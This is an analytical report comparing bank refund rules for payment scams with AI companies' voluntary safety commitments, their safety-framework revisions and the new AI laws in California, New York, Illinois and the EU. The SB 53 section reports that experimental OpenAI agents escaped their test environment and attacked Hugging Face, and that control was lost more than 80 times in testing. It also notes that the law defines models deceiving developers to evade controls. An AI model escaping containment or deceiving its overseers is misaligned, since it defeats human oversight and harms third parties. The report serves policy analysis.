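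The timing suggests an attempt to pre-empt a law, though both sides may equally have been responding to the same rise in scams. Any such attempt failed quickly. Unlike the British law, the Australian one gives victims no general right to a refund, only a route to compensation when a firm has failed in its duties, and it covers the social media and telecoms companies that British banks wanted to share the cost.

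New Zealand's banks kept to a voluntary code. In early 2024 the minister responsible for consumer affairs publicly pressed them to do more for scam victims. From 30 November 2025 their revised Code of Banking Practice committed them to measures such as payee checks and warnings, and to compensation of up to NZ$500,000 for customers whose bank had not carried them out. This is the closest of the three to the British Code, and it also came under political pressure, but compensation depends mainly on whether the bank did its job. The New Zealand code does not promise a refund to a careful customer whose bank met its commitments. In Britain this would have been a no-blame case, with a full refund.

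Ireland has binding rules on how firms treat customers but no general right to a refund for push payment fraud. The revised Consumer Protection Code has applied since March 2026, and McCurry's *Central Bank publishes new consumer protection code* describes it as rules that regulated firms must follow. The statutory right to a refund covers payments that the customer "did not specifically authorise", according to the central bank, quoted in Irish Legal News' *Central Bank*. An Irish homeowner who paid €10,000 to a fake builder would therefore be in much the same position as a British one before 2019.

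Irish payment firms recorded €179 million of fraudulent payments in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that €112.7 million of this was lost and that customers bore €84 million of the loss, about three quarters. These figures include card fraud and other unauthorised payments, so they do not show what share of push payment fraud losses was refunded.

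On 4 December 2026 the central bank published a review of the main retail banks and a sample of payment firms. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* puts push payment fraud at €74.8 million, or more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024. That is only 42% of the €179 million, so the two percentages must be based on different totals. The review found that firms had invested in detecting fraud but needed to investigate every suspected case promptly, trace lost money, keep clear records, support vulnerable customers and compensate customers "where appropriate".

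British inspectors had made several of the same criticisms in 2020, including poor records and too little attention to vulnerable customers. The Irish central bank is a statutory regulator that can fine firms, so its demands carry more weight than the Lending Standards Board's did. But "where appropriate" leaves each firm to decide who deserves a refund, as the Code largely did. In November 2025 negotiators for the European Union's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed on a firmer regulation. It would make payment firms refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank, but the homeowner with the fake builder would still have no automatic refund.

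## What AI companies promised and how far they kept it

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities and guard against misuse. Unlike the banks, they have had no inspector or ombudsman, so outsiders have judged them mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign.

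The companies undertook to:

- try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models, using both their own staff and outsiders (known as red-teaming);
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that anyone would need to steal in order to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people recognise sound and images made by AI;
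- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as paying people who find vulnerabilities, but others are almost impossible to check. On research, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children, but nobody defined any of these aims.

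The July text also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that only equalled the best from rival companies. The September text instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and the White House set up no way to monitor them in the meantime.

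### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using words from the text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole group settled their disagreements. The researchers used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a company a point if those documents showed that it had done what it promised.

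| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on keeping such commitments.

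A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored nothing for them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average on that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is too high if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) Some of the eleven hardly develop models, and others may have kept quiet because describing their defences would help a thief.

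High scores also need to be read with care. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

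The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, largely because the wording was vague. If two researchers with the same documents cannot agree whether a company kept a promise, the company can easily persuade itself that it did.

Companies did best where they had commercial reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared private information with the government, by giving its AI safety institute access to their models, and no company did enough to help citizens understand the technology. Because companies may have done some of this anyway, the scores can't show how much the promises changed what they did. Wang and colleagues wanted signatories to publish a report after six months on what they had done differently, which would have started to answer that question.

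### A more specific promise at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists most of the big American developers among them, along with Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Meta and xAI signed too, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the 16. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

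Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most capable models and what it will do about them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The promise to publish was the clearest that AI companies had yet made to governments, because anyone can see whether a document exists. The promise to hold back a dangerous model was weaker than it sounded, because each company was to set its own limit on acceptable risk.

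At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, in November 2023, four developers agreed to let British government experts test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), citing Politico, reported that three of them had not yet given this access by late April 2024. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

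Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine companies, seven of which had signed at the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral had not, and neither had the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba. So two of the seven signatories had not published a framework, which was the easiest promise to keep. Most of the others had kept it at least in form. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counted 11 companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which was the first.

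### Report cards from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year, giving companies letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 topics up to 3 June. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

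The winter 2025 edition covered eight of the same companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The table's scores run from 0 to 4.3, and its last two columns give grades from the 2026 edition.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, 2026 | Safety framework | Plans for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
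| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the report still lists it as a C+ in one place. The institute also added two topics (safety incidents and military use) and one expert to the panel. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much too wide for these factors to explain.

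The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One topic is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that has kept every promise can still lose marks for not endorsing the statement. The experts also chose how much weight to give each topic within an area. Their grades are informed opinions, unlike Wang and colleagues' scores, which are closer to a count.

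Some of the index's findings are more useful than its grades. The experts found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some paid their outside testers. Few frameworks set a measurable threshold for stricter safeguards. xAI's thresholds were not tied to its decisions about releasing models, so the company could exceed one without consequence.

### What public documents cannot reveal

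The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders often can't tell whether it has a poor safety programme or is just secretive about a good one.

OpenAI disclosed in its questionnaire answers that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The published test results recorded that outside testing took place, but someone reading only those could reasonably have assumed that it was finished before staff began using the model widely. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this timing, so it would be unfair to conclude that its practice was worse than the others'.

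Public documents are also poor evidence of what a company would do under pressure. A framework describes what the company will do if a model becomes too dangerous, and until that happens outsiders can only check whether the company has changed the text.

### How Anthropic took out its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model if the model had certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

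Under the original text, if the safeguards were not ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It included an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund traced how Anthropic widened this exception. From the second version, in October 2024, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act.

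The company kept some of its promises when they came due. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards known as ASL-3, which made its filters for dangerous biological content more sophisticated. But the same month it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. In March it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance.

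The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the measures for containing the most dangerous future models in the second group and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

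Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found the thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would be so expensive.

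These are serious arguments, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals overtook it, had not yet arisen. It also wrote that it had met the existing requirements at a reasonable cost. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it could become difficult.

The table shows what each version required if Anthropic had a model in the most dangerous class without adequate safeguards. In the February 2026 version, that class means models that can compress roughly two years of past AI progress into one.

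| Position of rivals | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its own safeguards | No duty to pause |

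The situation in the last row is the most likely in a close race. The new promises to delay also depend on Anthropic having "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals' models and safeguards, and companies keep that information secret. If Anthropic is unsure, neither promise requires it to delay.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models that it uses only internally. It would also publish safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and grade itself on them. An outside party would check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. Outside experts would review the risk reports only in some circumstances, none of which applied to its models at the time. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May.

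The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regarded any AI company's safety commitments as worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

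Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also faulted the company for letting people think the old promise was firmer than it was, and for not pushing harder for regulation if it believed no company could act alone. The new reports would still leave Anthropic "grading its own homework".

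Their argument for honesty is reasonable, but dropping the old promise loses one of its benefits. A company that has publicly promised to pause has to explain itself if it carries on, and that explanation would warn everybody else. A company is less likely to raise the same alarm by publishing a risk report in which it finds unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

### The same exception at other companies

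The 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the commitments to pause that it had made in earlier versions of its framework.

The companies gave similar reasons. One Anthropic executive thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

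Each exception is understandable, but together they let one careless company undo the promises of all the others. Suppose five companies are close to building the same dangerous model, and four of them may relax their safeguards if a rival does. If the fifth has weak safeguards, the other four can all lower theirs without breaking their own policies.

All four companies promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. None has had to renounce that promise openly, because each decides which risks are too great. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable, although laws in the European Union and some American states now require companies to publish frameworks.

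### Calls to slow down, autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of an agreed slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that none of them had offered to go first. A pause would require leading companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on the same terms, which each could verify.

That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that applied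 to everyone would suit the company in front, which is a reason to examine its proposals carefully but not to reject them.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it called for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord created no legally binding rules, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

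Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record public offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Public shareholders may make it harder for the company to slow down, and critics already thought it was moving too fast. In the 2026 index, several of the experts had described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves itself) and risking a permanent loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

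On 30 November Amodei defended Anthropic's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its good practices spread because rivals had to match them to attract staff. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

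He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved from building more capable models to safety work. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones.

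Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying its model without waiting for competitors, which it had said in February it could not promise to do. But nothing obliges the company to do so again. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The delay covers only one company's next model, though, and Gangwar asked whether any other company would slow down too.

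Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, testing by government or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a ban on training or releasing models beyond certain capabilities without matching safeguards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei opened his essay by asserting, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everybody did their job.

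*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day. Karpf noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk had already responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But the Future of Life Institute found that the companies' earlier calls for a pause did not define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide.

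## Which AI promises have become law

Congress has not passed the law that Amodei asked for in November 2026, but three American states and the European Union already have laws that make some of the companies' promises compulsory. California was the first of the states to act, when its governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. In AGORA's database copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators explain that the big developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The British regulator had made much the same complaint about refunds.

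| Measure | Who it covers | What they must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
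| California, SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500m in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two groups | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, file a disclosure statement | The Department of Financial Services | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
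| US federal testing scheme | Companies that choose to take part | Nothing compulsory; the government asks for up to 30 days' access before release | Federal agencies | None | Ordered June 2026, framework finished that August |

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act is modelled on the other two states' laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

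The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations by a computer. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so a company could have to do a full risk assessment for the EU on a model that California's law doesn't cover.

Under SB 53, companies with powerful models and modest revenue must report critical incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the Act's penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over that threshold and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion, which the EU could fine up to $600 million.

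China has regulated chatbots and similar services since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules are mainly about content and do not require providers to have a framework for extreme risks. British ministers said in July 2024 that they would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but they had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

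### Publishing a framework and following it

The laws impose four kinds of duty: publishing a safety framework, following it, reporting incidents, and meeting a standard that someone else sets. California and New York rely on the first three.

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models the developer uses only internally. But the developer only has to describe "how" it approaches each topic. It chooses its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them.

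The duty to comply is the bigger change. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, then releases one without the test. In 2025 this would have embarrassed the company, but since January 2026 it has been a violation, for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. If the company had promised only to "consider" outside testing, there would probably be no violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, or fewer of them.

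SB 53 also lets companies change their commitments, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Act was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and nothing in it would have prevented this. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons together.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the compliance duty. It said OpenAI had committed itself to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group cannot test the allegation in court, because only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

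New York's law is similar to California's. Davis Polk, a law firm, says its central duty is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, and the New York State Senate's text repeats some of California's statement of purpose almost word for word. Two differences may matter more than the shared wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services, better known for supervising banks and insurers, gets broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, which it could use to clarify what the Act leaves vague. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay towards the cost of oversight, and face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

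### Which incidents count

A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines are strict, but California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury;
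- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed that November. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more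 than 80 times during testing.

Most of those episodes probably did not have to be reported. Nobody appears to have died or been hurt, and a break-in at one company is unlikely to cost $1 billion. Only the last item on the list might apply, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of its models dozens of times without having to file an incident report with the state.

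In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that work remains to get the government enough information about serious incidents. They describe the Act as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, with companies designing their own safety practices and public bodies checking their claims. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not detached from it.

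The provisions for checking compliance are weaker so far. SB 53 creates no inspectors. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but it will anonymise and combine the information, as the Lending Standards Board did when it reported on its inspections of the banks.

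That leaves employees as an important source of information. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update their directors on it each quarter. The Act does not protect staff whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, though other whistleblower laws may.

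### California's case against OpenAI

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued in mid-November. It is the most serious legal action yet over a frontier developer's safety practices, but the front of the complaint cites California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

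The complaint does accuse OpenAI of the kind of conduct that SB 53 was meant to deter. It alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, broke its internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

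The remedies may explain the choice of law. Under SB 53's penalty clause, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. In a public nuisance case, it can ask a court to order the company to stop the danger, which is what Bonta wants. The older laws also avoid arguments over whether the Hugging Face attack was "catastrophic", and they would have given California a case even without SB 53.

### A standard set by somebody else

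The duties described so far hold companies only to their own safety standards. Illinois goes further by requiring independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). These audits can catch a company that ignores its safety framework, but whether they can also catch a bad framework depends on the standard auditors use to judge it.

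The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of an outside standard that applies whatever a company has promised. It requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models adequately secure and report serious incidents. These duties are very general, since companies could interpret "state of the art" and "adequate" in many ways.

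The EU therefore added a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and keeps to the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign must, in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "demonstrate compliance through other means".

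The EU code falls between a voluntary code and a law. A British bank could avoid the refund Code's duty to refund by staying out of it, but an AI company that stays out of the EU code still has every duty in the Act and loses only the agreed way of proving that it has met them.

The safety chapter turns several of the older promises into commitments with deadlines. Signatories must write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and report on each model before it reaches the market. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, with the two-day deadline applying to severe disruption of critical infrastructure. They need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that helps reduce the risks, so California is stricter on publication.

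Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As with the Seoul promise, each company sets its own criteria, but here a regulator can ask to see the reasoning.

### Who signed, and what refusing costs

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic and Cohere. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the first list.

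Meta refused altogether. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. If he is right about the second point, staying out makes sense, because Meta can aim only for what the Act requires. But Meta then has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, without relying on a text the office has already accepted.

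The Commission promises signatories "increased trust". In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) was more concrete, writing that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta declined and went on operating, so signing was not forced, but the promise of smaller fines still put pressure on companies. During the first year, nobody could know how much smaller the fines would be, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

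### What the companies wanted from the states

California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53 was milder from the start, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, arguing that without a law, competition would push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic already published a framework, so the bill would require little change from it, and it would also bind its rivals. OpenAI had asked the governor that August to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final Act includes a narrow version of this idea, which allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least as strict.

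Opponents won larger changes. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, its sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Losing the audits mattered most, because they would have given the state the outside check it still lacks.

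New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also had her state's bill cut back. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, kept several of its original provisions in the compromise, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law while asking for a federal one. Large developers had by then accepted the California model, and a second state with nearly the same rules added little to their costs.

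### Attempts to override the states

President Trump wants one national AI policy, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The state laws on frontier developers have stayed in place because an executive order cannot repeal a state law and, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the test case so far is Colorado's AI law.

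Congress could override state laws on AI development. On 4 June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would set them aside for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

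On paper, the audits would be a stricter check on the four companies than anything in SB 53. But if Congress suspended the state laws before federal auditors were ready, there could be a period with neither in force. SB 53 would automatically stop applying wherever federal law overrode it.

The White House has kept its scheme voluntary. An order in June 2026 asked developers to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The government cannot block a launch, whatever the assessment finds (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not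 tell what the companies had agreed to let the government test.

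## Which lessons from the payments case apply to frontier AI

Push payment fraud and frontier AI pose very different dangers, so a lesson from one could easily be wrong for the other. Fraud is easy to count, and British payment firms receive hundreds of thousands of claims a year, enough to show when one firm refuses far more of them than its rivals. The worst AI harms may be so rare that nobody can tell whether a rule has reduced them. Suppose serious AI accidents happen twice a year on average and a new law halves the rate. A year with one accident would look like success, but even without the law there would be a 41% chance of one accident or none.

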